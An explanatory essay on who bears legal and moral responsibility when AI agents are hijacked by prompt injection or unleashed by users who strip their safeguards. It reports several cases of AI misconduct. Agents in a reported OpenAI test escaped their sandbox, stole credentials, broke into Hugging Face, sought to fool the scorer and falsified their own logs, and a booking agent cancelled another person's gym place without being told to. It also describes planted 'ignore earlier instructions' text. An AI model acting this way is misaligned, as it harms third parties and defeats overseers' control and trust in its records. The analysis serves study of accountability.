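# Allocating responsibility for harm done by hijacked or deliberately unleashed AI agents

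## The parties, two example cases and the basic terms

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to take actions, such as sending messages, running code or spending money, to reach a goal. When an agent causes harm, a judge, a legislator or a company's lawyer has to decide who is responsible. This is hard in two kinds of case. An agent is hijacked when an outsider takes it over while it is doing legitimate work for someone else. It is unleashed when a user removes or bypasses its safeguards and then sets it to work on something harmful, or without limits. Both cases involve a human wrongdoer, but that person may be impossible to find or have almost no assets, and other people made choices without which the harm would not have happened.

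The word "agent" has no settled meaning. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of large AI developers, describes an agent as a system that uses outside tools to carry out tasks for a user. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-backed survey of the science, adds that an agent works with little or no human oversight. This matters for responsibility because often nobody was watching when the harm happened.

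A language model alone only produces text. To make an agent, a programmer wraps the model in a second program called a harness. The harness passes the model's output to tools (a browser, a mailbox, a payment system), adds the results to the model's input, and runs the model again, repeating until the task ends. The harm an agent can do therefore depends at least as much on its tools as on its model. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an attack that does little harm when an agent has narrow permissions can lead to data theft when the agent has broad access to files and stored passwords. Often one company trains the model and another chooses the tools.

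### Who stands behind an agent

The developer is the company or group that trains and releases the model. The deployer is the company that builds the model into an application and runs it, for itself or for its customers. The user is the person who gives the agent its task. Some cases also involve an attacker, an outsider who makes someone else's agent act against that person's wishes.

Each party controls something different. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers can anticipate how customers will use a model and work on its defences against manipulation. Deployers can confine the agent to a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), give it only the access it needs, watch for odd behaviour and keep logs. Users decide what to entrust to the agent, and the possible damage grows with the permissions they grant. The Forum is an association of developers, who benefit when others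 share the responsibility, but its description of what each party controls seems about right.

One person or company can fill several roles. A developer that sells its own agent is also the deployer, and someone who downloads a model and runs it at home is both user and deployer. More peripheral parties include the makers of the agent's tools, the websites it visits, and the cloud companies that rent out the computers. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an incident in Australia in which a user asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another person from the class. Even this minor case involves the user, whoever supplied the agent, and the developer of the underlying model.

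### How an attacker hijacks an agent

The usual way to hijack an agent is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads so that it follows them as if they came from its user. This works because a language model receives all its text as one stream of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The stream contains the deployer's instructions, the user's request, and whatever the agent has fetched, such as a web page or an email, which the harness appends. The model predicts the next token from this stream, and nothing in that process marks some of the text as instructions and the rest as information.

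David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's screening tool in the post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The tool uses a model with instructions to score each CV against the job requirements. A candidate hides a line in their CV instructing the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application. The model may follow that line as if it were one of the tool's own instructions.

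Older software had a weakness that looks similar. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers learned to tell the database engine which parts of a query are data, so that it never treats those parts as commands. Language models have no equivalent mechanism, which is why David C thinks the risk may never go away entirely. The post instead describes the model as a "confusable deputy", an assistant with real authority whom a stranger can talk into using it. This description is also useful for lawyers, because the attacker need not break into the deployer's computers or steal a password. The deployer's own agent does the damage, using access that the deployer gave it.

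Security specialists also speak of direct prompt injection, in which the user types the overriding text. This belongs with the removal of safeguards, not with hijacking, because the user is giving the orders. Hidden text from outsiders can stay in an agent's memory and take effect during a later task, so the harm may occur long after the agent reads the text.

Attackers already try this. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports that hidden text can lead a web agent to falsify information, take unintended actions or expose sensitive material. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, Mascellino (2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites hiding text meant to steer agents into cryptocurrency payments. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026), whose firm sells protection against such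 attacks, found in a test that a digital bank's assistant could treat the description on an incoming transfer as an instruction. There is good evidence that the method works and that people attempt it, but much less evidence of how often they succeed, since a website with hidden text has not necessarily caught anyone.

### How a user removes safeguards

Developers of the major models generally train them to refuse harmful requests, and many companies add filters that screen inputs and outputs. How a user gets past these safeguards depends on where the model runs.

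A hosted model stays on a company's computers, and an ordinary user can only send it requests. To get around its safeguards, the user has to jailbreak it, which means wording a request so that the safeguards fail. The company can still notice the misuse, close the account and change the model for everyone.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Users don't need clever wording to get around its safeguards, because they can leave out the filters, which are separate programs, and retrain or edit the weights until the model stops refusing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes external safeguards on open-weight models as trivial to disable, and puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones. A developer also can't take back a release. Bengio and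 colleagues point out that a hosting site can delete its copy, which puts off casual users, but anyone who saved the weights still has them.

Many people alter models in this way. 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, counted 3,471 original models without their safeguards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 repackaged copies. It also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend such models. It classed 25% of these applications as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, meaning that their functions could serve honest or harmful ends. The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain because the Hugging Face figures count repositories, several of which may hold the same model, and because a language model did the sorting. Even if a third of the originals were counted in error, more than two thousand would remain.

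The repackaging also brings in a party that the usual list leaves out, the person who removed the model's refusals. That person may be a stranger to whoever uses the model, and may have removed the refusals months earlier and posted the result for anyone to download.

### The two cases

Two invented cases, with fixed figures, make the rest easier to follow.

In the hijacking case, a travel company runs a booking agent on a hosted model from an outside developer. A customer asks the agent to compare hotels. One review it reads contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them and sends out customers' card details. The customers lose $1,000,000, and nobody finds the attacker.

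For this to happen, the agent needed access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send information out. Practitioners call this combination the "lethal trifecta", and the Frontier Model Forum reports a proposal that no agent should have all three at once. The attacker in the hijacking case supplied only a hotel review. The attack worked because the travel company's design gave the agent all three, and the underlying model could not distinguish the review from an instruction.

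In the unleashing case, a man downloads an open-weight model and removes its refusals. He gives it a server and tells it to make money by extortion, then loses control of it. The agent attacks a clinic, which loses $10 million. The man has $50,000 in assets. He is both user and deployer, and there is no outside attacker. The remaining party is the developer, which published the weights and had no control over them afterwards.

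In July 2026, the cloud security firm Sysdig described the nearest real event, which it judged to be the first documented extortion operation that a language model ran from start to finish. The agent got into an exposed server, moved on to its intended target and attacked the victim's main database. Expel's *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)* (2026), a post from another security firm, disputes how automated the operation was. Expel thinks a person still directed the model, and that the person was unskilled, because the operation kept no keys to unlock the victim's data and gave no bitcoin address for payment. It concludes that accountability leads back to the human behind the agent. That is a reasonable answer to whom to blame, and in the unleashing case, holding the human accountable is worth $50,000 to the clinic.

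### Blame, guilt and liability

Blame is a moral judgement that a person acted wrongly and deserves reproach. Criminal guilt is a court's finding that someone committed an offence, for which the state may punish them. For most serious offences, the prosecutor must prove a guilty state of mind, such as intent, as well as the act. Civil liability is a legal duty to compensate another person for a loss, usually with money, and it often requires no bad intent.

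Blame, guilt and liability can fall on different people. Suppose a manager at the travel company had read a warning about hidden instructions in hotel reviews and had shelved it to meet a launch date. The attacker committed a crime, though without an arrest no court will convict anyone of it. The manager stole nothing and probably broke no criminal law, but customers who learn about the warning will blame the manager, with some justification. If the customers can make anyone pay, it will most likely be the company, even though its shareholders may never have heard of prompt injection. In the unleashing case, the same man is to blame, guilty and liable, but that hardly helps the clinic.

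A court can find a party civilly liable on more than one basis. Negligence is liability for harm that someone caused by failing to take reasonable care. Strict liability applies whether or not the defendant took reasonable care, but the victim must still show that the defendant's product or activity caused the harm. Vicarious liability makes one party liable for a wrong committed by another acting on its behalf, as when an employer pays for harm caused by an employee's careless driving on the job.

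The travel company's customers would have to prove different things under each type of liability. In negligence, they would have to show that a careful company would not have let this agent read strangers' reviews while it held card details and could send them out. Under strict liability, they would not have to show this. Vicarious liability would require a wrong by someone acting for the company, and it is not obvious that software can qualify as such a person.

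According to Axios, a core dispute is whether AI companies should be strictly liable for harm or liable only if they failed to take reasonable precautions. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is difficult while the industry is still working out what counts as careful practice.

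### What an allocation is for

Allocating responsibility means deciding who bears a loss and how much each party bears. An allocation should compensate the victims, who did nothing wrong in either example case. It should also be fair, so that what each party pays bears some relation to what it did. And it should prevent harm by giving people who can reduce the danger a reason to do so beforehand. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers currently bear only some of the potential cost of the risks their models create. A company in that position has less reason to spend on safety than the full danger would justify, and liability is one way to close that gap.

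The unleashing case shows how these aims can conflict. It is fair for the man to pay, because he chose extortion and removed the model's refusals to pursue it. But if he alone pays, the clinic recovers at most $50,000 and is left with a loss of at least $9,950,000. If the developer is a large company, it is the only party with enough money to compensate the clinic in full. If the rules for sharing a loss let the clinic collect that money, the developer pays for the man's crime even though it built refusals into its model and he removed them.

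The aim of preventing future harm doesn't settle who should pay either. The man already stands to lose everything he owns, so a larger civil judgment cannot make him more careful, though the threat of prison might. The developer would respond to a bill for $9,950,000, and might put more work into making refusals hard to remove. But it might also stop publishing weights, and researchers and small companies that use its models honestly would then lose access to future ones.

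## Establishing whether the agent was hijacked, unleashed or acting on its own

The two example cases come with their facts supplied. In a real dispute nobody starts out knowing that a hotel review contained hidden instructions, or that a man stripped the refusals from a model before using it. The travel company's customers see strange charges on their cards, and the clinic sees unfamiliar logins. Someone then has to work backwards from the damage to a person. Three questions, taken in this order, do most of the sorting:

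1. Whose instruction did the harmful step follow?
2. Did that person have authority to give it?
3. Had someone removed a safeguard?

The harmful step is the particular action that did the damage, not the task as a whole. In the hijacking case, the customer set the task, but the instruction to send out card details was in the review, so an investigator who considered only who set the task would wrongly focus on the customer.

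Authority here means authority over the agent, not a legal right to do the act. The attacker had no authority over the travel company's agent, so the agent was hijacked. The extortionist had complete authority over the agent he ran on his own server, although he had no right to attack a clinic. He had also removed the model's refusals, so his agent was unleashed. If he had removed nothing and the model had complied, he would be just as guilty, but the developer could not blame his tampering, and its safeguards would come under much closer scrutiny.

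Sometimes an investigation finds no attacker, only a person who asked the agent for something harmless. If no human sought the harm, the agent acted on its own. This identifies only where the harmful step came from, not who is to blame, and somebody may still have been careless in setting the agent up.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The leading example of an agent acting on its own comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on a set of exercises called ExploitGym. Each exercise requires a model to break into software through a known flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and some may be impossible. The tests ran in a sandbox that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI had left off the filters it puts on its public models so that it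 could measure the models' full abilities.

Agents in the sandbox could install software from Artifactory, a package store on OpenAI's own network that had access to the internet. From 8 July agents exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to send requests to the internet, and they left messages for one another in the names of its folders. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them through these messages. A day later agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of the machines that process its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

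*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the outside testing group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Hugging Face's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* reconstructs some 17,600 actions over about four and a half days, including roughly two and a half days inside the company's systems.

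Nobody at OpenAI asked for any of this. The two investigations differ somewhat on what the agents were looking for. OpenAI describes a search for ready-made solutions, while METR thinks the agents were mainly looking for clues about the automatic scorer so that they could fool it. Whether the agents count as hijacked, unleashed or acting on their own doesn't depend on which account is right.

Tracing the instructions takes some care because agents were giving each other orders. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that noted in its written reasoning that its task did not cover Hugging Face. It paused, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. Since that instruction came from software, an investigator has to keep tracing back to a person. Here, the trail ends with OpenAI staff who had set a hacking exercise inside a sandbox.

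The safeguards are harder to interpret, because OpenAI had deliberately reduced them. In NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected to the word "rogue". He argued that switching off safeguards is a human decision, and that talk of an AI acting on its own shifts some of the blame away from the company. His complaint about the company's publicity is fair, but reduced safeguards alone don't make this an unleashing. OpenAI reduced them to measure a model in what it believed was an isolated environment, whereas the man in the unleashing case removed them to extort money.

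The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* describes a similar dispute, over whether a machine escaped by itself or an engineer misconfigured a sandbox, and treats the answer as deciding what OpenAI owes. But both can be true, since a misconfigured sandbox can let an agent take steps that nobody requested.

OpenAI also had warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning, responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July the company discovered that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory. It took the system offline, patched it, and resumed the hacking tests two days later. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests.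 It now estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

The victim noticed first. Hugging Face's own detection system picked up the intrusion, and the company announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions more than 17,000 recorded events, but the company could not tell which model was behind them. It supposed that an attacker was using either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. Even with a detailed record of what had happened on its own servers, a specialist AI company had in effect taken the incident for the work of an agent unleashed by a criminal.

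OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an alert about OpenAI's internal systems set off an investigation. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion, which connected the two investigations. OpenAI made its role public the next day.

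Hugging Face had the record of what the agents did on its servers, but OpenAI had nearly all the evidence of why they did it: the tasks, the message board and the transcripts of the agents' reasoning. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish those transcripts. The Next Web observed that nothing forced OpenAI to do so, since Hugging Face had not sued at that point and no regulator had ordered disclosure. METR's investigators did get about 1,300 transcripts during six days at OpenAI's offices, which was unusually good access for outsiders but depended on OpenAI's invitation. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could redact non-public information, though METR says it lost nothing important to its conclusions except where its report notes otherwise.

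### The fitness class

The Australian fitness-class incident is harder to classify, although much less was at stake. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* gives the fullest account. A man named only as Andrew was using OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model carry out tasks using websites, calendars and email. He asked it to book his morning gym classes, and it found a way around the booking limits and reserved places months ahead. He then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. The agent reported that it had "tested" a cancellation on the person in first place, that the cancellation had gone through, and that Andrew had moved from fourth to third. When he told it to undo this, it replied that it could not.

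Going by the messages as reported, Andrew does not seem to have told the agent to cancel another person's place. He wanted to move up the waiting list, which usually requires somebody ahead to drop out, but he only asked whether it was possible. Asking a receptionist the same question would not be an instruction to remove someone. ASD (2026), the Australian government's signals and cyber security agency, described the removal as an unintended way of achieving the task, which the user had not explicitly approved. This reading would be less convincing if Andrew already knew, when he asked about the waiting list, that the agent had broken the gym's rules to make his earlier bookings, because he would then have been asking for more from an agent he knew to cheat.

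Andrew had authority over his agent but not over other people's bookings. No report suggests that he removed a safeguard. Niusha Shafiabady of Australian Catholic University told Information Age that OpenClaw supplies tools and access without strong guardrails, and responsibility for safeguards that never existed lies with whoever designed the product. The model also matters, because the incident would look much more like an unleashing if Andrew had used a copy with its refusals removed. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, said that the latest models from leading laboratories will usually reject such behaviour. Andrew was reportedly using Anthropic's Claude, but nobody has specified the exact model.

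On the reported facts, the agent acted on its own, but those facts are poorly established. They come from Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products, and ASD relied on the same news report as everyone else. Someone with the full conversation and the gym's server logs could probably settle the question in an afternoon.

### What evidence decides the matter, and who has it

Five kinds of evidence do most of the work, and the victim usually holds very little of it.

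| Evidence | What it helps to settle | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs: the user's request, the deployer's instructions, fetched pages and emails, stored memory | Whose instruction the harmful step followed | The deployer; for a hosted model, sometimes the developer for a limited time |
| Tool calls: each command, message or payment, with its time | Which step did the damage | The deployer, and any outside service that received the call, including the victim's |
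| Permissions | What the agent could reach, and who gave it that access | The deployer, or the user who connected the accounts |
| Model version and settings | Which safeguards were on, and which model to test again | The developer of a hosted model; whoever runs an open-weight one |
| Alterations to the weights or filters | Whether someone removed a safeguard | Whoever runs the model; sometimes the site that distributed the altered copy |

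Alterations to a model are fairly easy to prove if the police find the machine it ran on. An expert can compare the weights on the extortionist's server with the ones the developer published. Any difference shows that someone changed them, but not who did. The extortionist may have downloaded a copy that a stranger had already altered, so the prosecutor would also want his download history.

Missing records of the agent's inputs hinder an investigation most. Suppose the travel company logs each customer's request and each tool call but, to save storage, keeps only the addresses of the pages its agent reads and not their text. After the theft, the attacker deletes the review. The log now shows a customer asking about hotels and the agent opening twenty pages, then sending card details to an unknown address. With no sign of an outsider, anyone reading it would conclude that the model had malfunctioned,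 and the travel company could credibly demand that the developer pay for the loss. One saved paragraph from the review would reveal the hijack and also draw attention to the company's own design.

The party that decides how much to log can benefit from logging too little. If no text survives, the developer may be tempted to suggest that there must have been an injection, which the customers can't disprove. Because injected text can stay in an agent's memory, a log of only the final task may miss an instruction that arrived weeks earlier.

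Running the agent again only partly fills the gap. A model's output varies between runs, and the developer may have updated or retired the version involved, so a single rerun in which nothing goes wrong proves very little. Repeated runs are better evidence. If the agent sent out card details in 40 of 100 trials with the review and in none of 100 trials without it, few judges would doubt the cause. But that experiment requires the text of the review, the same model and the same permissions.

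Even a full log can be wrong, because an agent may be able to falsify it. METR found that agents in the OpenAI tests had researched ways to falsify their own transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, they had succeeded in falsifying parts of the record, for instance by replacing the command that ran with a different one. All the falsification METR saw was small, but it is still a good reason to prefer records that the agent cannot write to, such as a bank's list of payments or the logs on the victim's own server.

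Searching the logs is also expensive. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had searched more than 7 billion logs by early August, using 3 million hours of processor time. Experts Forlini consulted valued the computing at between $4 million and $15 million, which the clinic could not afford even if it were given the logs.

### Getting the records through a court

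A victim without access to the records can ask a court to order disclosure. In the United States, a plaintiff whose complaint survives the first challenge can demand relevant documents from the defendant and subpoena them from outsiders. By then, the records are often gone. Under the federal rules, a company must take reasonable steps to keep electronic records once it should expect a lawsuit. If it fails to do so and the lost records cannot be replaced, the judge may order measures to offset the other side's disadvantage. The judge may let the jury presume that the lost records were unfavourable only if the company meant to keep them from its opponent. The rule does not cover a log that the travel company never made. Early requests to preserve evidence are therefore useful, and Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have sent one to OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident.

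English courts can also order someone who became innocently mixed up in a wrong to reveal who committed it. In the hijacking case, the customers might seek such an order against the operator of the site that hosted the hotel review. The operator may know who posted the review and may have kept the deleted text.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which counts software as a product, goes further for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. This requires more than a bare suspicion but less than proof of the case. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to protect trade secrets.

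Article 10 leaves the claimant with the burden of proving the defect, the damage and the causal link, and then lightens it with presumptions. A court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- the defendant fails to disclose evidence that the court ordered it to produce;
- the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

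Once the claimant has established a defect, the court must presume that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, especially because of technical complexity, the claimant need only show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, and the court must presume whichever was too hard to prove. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

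This is a large improvement for someone hurt by an AI product, because a company that withholds its logs risks losing on the question of defect. Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so it is less clear what happens when the logs never existed. The claimant would probably have to rely on the presumption that applies when proof is excessively difficult, and judges have yet to say how much difficulty is excessive.

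However, the Directive would not help the victims in either example. Only natural persons can claim under it, which rules out companies such as the clinic and Hugging Face. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss or corruption of data, with exceptions for property and data used for professional purposes. The travel company's customers are natural persons, but their loss was purely financial, which the Directive does not cover. A patient injured because the attack disabled the clinic's equipment could invoke Articles 9 and 10, provided that the claim concerned a defective product. Everyone else has to rely on national rules of evidence, which vary considerably.

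### Inferring fault from the accident

American courts have an older way of helping a plaintiff who can't find out what went wrong inside the defendant's business. It comes from an English case of 1863, in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He could not say what the workers upstairs had done wrong, and the court held that he didn't have to, since barrels don't normally fall out of windows unless someone is careless. This is called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In its traditional form, the plaintiff must show that such an accident ordinarily doesn't happen without negligence, that the defendant controlled whatever caused it, and that the plaintiff did not bring it about. In most states the jury may then infer negligence, but it doesn't have to.

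Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, made this kind of argument to Axios. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault without access to the underlying data. "Courts need not always pierce the black box to assign liability," Lior said. The argument is sound for the car, and it would spare many plaintiffs the expense of searching billions of logs.

It is doubtful how far carelessness can be inferred from the accident itself when an AI agent is involved. People know how a carefully built car behaves at a red light, but they have little experience of how often carefully built agents go wrong. If David C is right that prompt injection may never go away entirely, some hijackings will happen to companies that took every reasonable precaution, so a hijacking alone would be weak evidence of carelessness. Control is also divided. One company trained the travel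 agent's model, another chose its tools and permissions, and a stranger wrote the review, so the accident may suggest that someone was careless without indicating which of them it was.

One exception applies when control is divided. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. California's supreme court allowed the inference against all the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him, partly because none of them would otherwise have had a reason to explain what happened. A victim is in a similar position when a developer and a deployer blame each other. But courts have rarely applied this reasoning outside medical cases, and the travel company and its model supplier were not jointly looking after anyone.

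The inference fits the Hugging Face incident much better. OpenAI trained the models, ran the tests and built the sandbox, so it shared control with no one. OpenAI could reply that its agents got out through flaws nobody knew about, and a jury would have to weigh that against the warnings in May and June. But a plaintiff has to know whom to sue before any inference can help, and when Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it did not know the agents were OpenAI's.

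## Judging who deserves blame

A harmful step can be traced to a person who doesn't deserve blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes two conditions that philosophers usually set for blame. The person must have acted with enough freedom and control (the control condition) and known enough about the act and its likely consequences (the knowledge condition). Most people would excuse a driver who lost control of the car during a first, unforeseeable seizure, and a nurse who injected a drug without knowing that somebody else had mislabelled it.

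The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* sets out the main views on how much knowledge blame requires. A person may have to actually realise that the conduct is wrong, or it may be enough that they could have realised it. Suppose nobody at the travel company had heard of prompt injection. If blame requires actual awareness, the staff are blameless unless they knowingly avoided finding out. If the capacity to find out is enough, they are probably to blame, since a UK government agency publishes warnings about it. The capacity view fits companies better, because requiring actual awareness would reward staff for skipping security briefings.

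### Control and knowledge in the two cases

The attacker in the hijacking case meets both conditions. The attacker wrote the hidden text so that an agent would obey it, and being unsure that it would work doesn't reduce the blame, just as a poor shot who fires at a stranger is no less to blame for hitting him. The customer who asked the agent to compare hotels meets neither condition.

The travel company controlled what its agent could access and could have kept card details away from an agent that reads strangers' reviews, so its blame depends mostly on what its staff knew or should have known. The developer trained the model and decided what to tell customers about its weaknesses. Prompt injection may have no complete cure, so the developer isn't to blame merely because its model was vulnerable. It could still be to blame if it left out a defence that worked or described the model as safer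 than its own tests showed.

In the unleashing case, the man could no longer stop the agent by the time it attacked the clinic, but he had control when he launched it. Philosophers commonly trace blame back to an earlier choice of this kind, as with a drunk driver who can no longer steer properly when he crashes.

The developer of the open-weight model gave up control when it published the weights. It knew nothing about this man, but with thousands of altered models already online, it could be nearly certain that somebody would strip out the refusals. Whether the release was wrong also depends on how dangerous the stripped model would be, how much honest users would benefit from the release, and whether criminals already had something equally capable.

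### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines which learn can cause harm for which nobody is to blame. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if that person had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. A learning machine changes its own behaviour as it runs, so its maker cannot predict everything it will do, and often its operator cannot supervise it either.
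3. Nobody, therefore, has enough control over some of the machine's actions.
4. It would be unfair to hold anybody responsible for those actions.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer neither programmed that behaviour nor could have predicted it. With an ordinary machine, the manual specifies what the machine will do, which gives the operator control and, with it, responsibility. Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that keeps learning. Matthias also thought society would not give these machines up, so the responsibility gap would keep growing.

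The premise about learning is somewhat out of date, because an agent's model weights usually stay fixed while it works. But the agent's behaviour is hardly any easier to predict, because developers train these models instead of writing their behaviour line by line, and agents read text that nobody has checked.

The more doubtful step is from "nobody could predict this action" to "nobody had enough control to be responsible". A drunk driver can't predict whether he will hit anyone, but people blame him for taking the risk. Matthias anticipated something like this objection, and argued that a statistical fact, such as 97% of lifts running close to their best performance, is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't help to assign responsibility. But people often assign responsibility on statistical grounds, as they do for drunk driving and unfenced swimming pools. Matthias also conceded that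 a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without properly advertising their dangers, though he regarded that as a separate point. That kind of responsibility is central to judging blame for AI agents, because somebody chose to release the model, connect it to a payment system and leave it running. That person may deserve blame for the risk even if nobody could foresee the particular accident.

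Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, accept that an agent's autonomy can shield its developer, deployer and user, because it obscures what each of them foresaw and intended. They want courts to examine the human choices that shaped the agent. The agent's safety features, for example, would serve as evidence of how much care its makers took.

Some gap remains after these replies. If everyone took all reasonable precautions and the agent still caused harm, nobody is to blame. But that is also true of ordinary accidents, and the absence of blame doesn't settle whether somebody should compensate the victims.

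A hijacking undermines the premise that nobody had enough control, because the attacker chose the outcome and relied on a known tendency of agents to obey planted text. At least one person is therefore to blame for the theft, and the argument can help only the travel company and the developer. It helps the extortionist in the unleashing case even less. Suppose his agent destroyed patient records that he had wanted to keep intact for ransom. He could truthfully say that he never wanted this, but by removing the agent's refusals and setting it loose, he accepted that it might do worse than he planned. The argument is stronger when nobody sought any harm, as in the break-in at Hugging Face, although OpenAI's earlier warnings weaken it there too.

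### Many hands and complicity

Blame can also seem to disappear when many people each make a seemingly small contribution to a large harm, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that carried out a request from someone other than its owner. It leaves open whether the fault lies with the requester, the agent, or the developers who gave the agent unrestricted access to a computer's command line.

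Suppose three teams built the travel company's agent, each adding one part of the lethal trifecta (access to private data, exposure to strangers' text and a way to send information out). Each feature is fairly harmless alone, but leaving out any one of them would have prevented the theft, so no team's contribution was small. However, no team knew what the others had built. The blame belongs mainly to whoever was supposed to check the whole design or, if nobody was, to the managers who never assigned that job.

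Individual contributions are small on model-sharing sites. If the extortionist had downloaded a model that a stranger had already stripped of its refusals, the stranger could say that the extortionist would otherwise have picked one of several thousand others. The philosopher Christopher Kutz thinks that people who intentionally take part in others' wrongdoing are complicit in it, meaning that they share the blame, even if their own part made no difference. This covers someone who uploads a stripped model and promotes it for extortion, but not someone who uploads it for researchers, or a developer who knew of a weakness and hoped nobody would exploit it.

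Other accounts of complicity require only a knowing contribution, so it matters exactly what the developer knew. Every developer of a hosted model knows that attackers will hijack some customers' agents, just as a lock maker knows that burglars will pick some of its locks, but nobody thinks that makes the lock maker complicit in burglary. It would be different if the developer learned that attackers were using a particular trick against travel companies, could have blocked it within a day, and waited until after a product launch. Even then, it seems more accurate to blame the developer for exposing customers to theft than for the theft itself. Criminal law often doesn't make this distinction. An English statute of 1861 lets courts punish someone who helps with a serious crime as if they had committed it. Kaiserman (2021) argues in *Against Accomplice Liability* that the law should abandon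 this general approach.

### Why blame need not add up to 100%

The blame a person deserves depends on what that person did and knew. More blame for one party doesn't mean less for the rest, though people often talk as if each accident came with a fixed amount to divide. If two people plan and carry out a robbery together, each is fully to blame, and discovering a third robber doesn't make the first two less so. In the same way, if it emerges that a manager at the travel company shelved a warning, the customers have one more person to blame, but the attacker is still as much to blame as before.

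Compensation does have a fixed total. The customers lost $1,000,000 and cannot recover it twice, so the parties' final shares must add up to 100% of whatever the customers recover.

Luck is another reason to separate blame from compensation. A rival travel company with an identical agent that no attacker happened to target would owe nobody compensation. Yet its staff took the same risk, and it is hard to see why they deserve less blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, Michael Zimmerman denies that the consequences of a wrong decision add to the blame for making it.

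### Whether the agent itself can be to blame

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, argues that anything that makes its own decisions is responsible for what it accepts and acts on, just as a catcher decides whether to catch a ball. Modern agents combine parts from many suppliers, so tracing a decision to one human may be impractical, and holding the agent responsible may be simpler. Burgess imagines society treating agents first as objects, then as minors, and only later as responsible individuals. Meanwhile, the agent's owner keeps ultimate responsibility.

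Some agents seem able to recognise a limit before crossing it. One noted that Hugging Face was outside its task, then went ahead anyway. If a human employee had done this, the note would be damning evidence against them.

The main argument against blaming an agent is that blame makes sense only towards someone who can understand why an act was wrong and answer for it. Mukherjee and Chang assume that today's systems lack consciousness and culpability. Training could lead an agent to write a note about a limit without any such understanding, and no agreed test can tell the difference. An agent also has no money or liberty to lose. Its developer can retrain it, but that is closer to repair than to punishment.

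In the two running cases, the agent would have a good excuse even if agents could deserve blame. The booking agent could not reliably tell the review from its user's instructions, so Burgess's comparison to a catcher, who can see who threw the ball, fails. The extortionist had altered his agent's model until it stopped refusing, which would give the agent a strong excuse, like that of a person whose conscience somebody else had surgically removed.

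### How people assign blame in experiments

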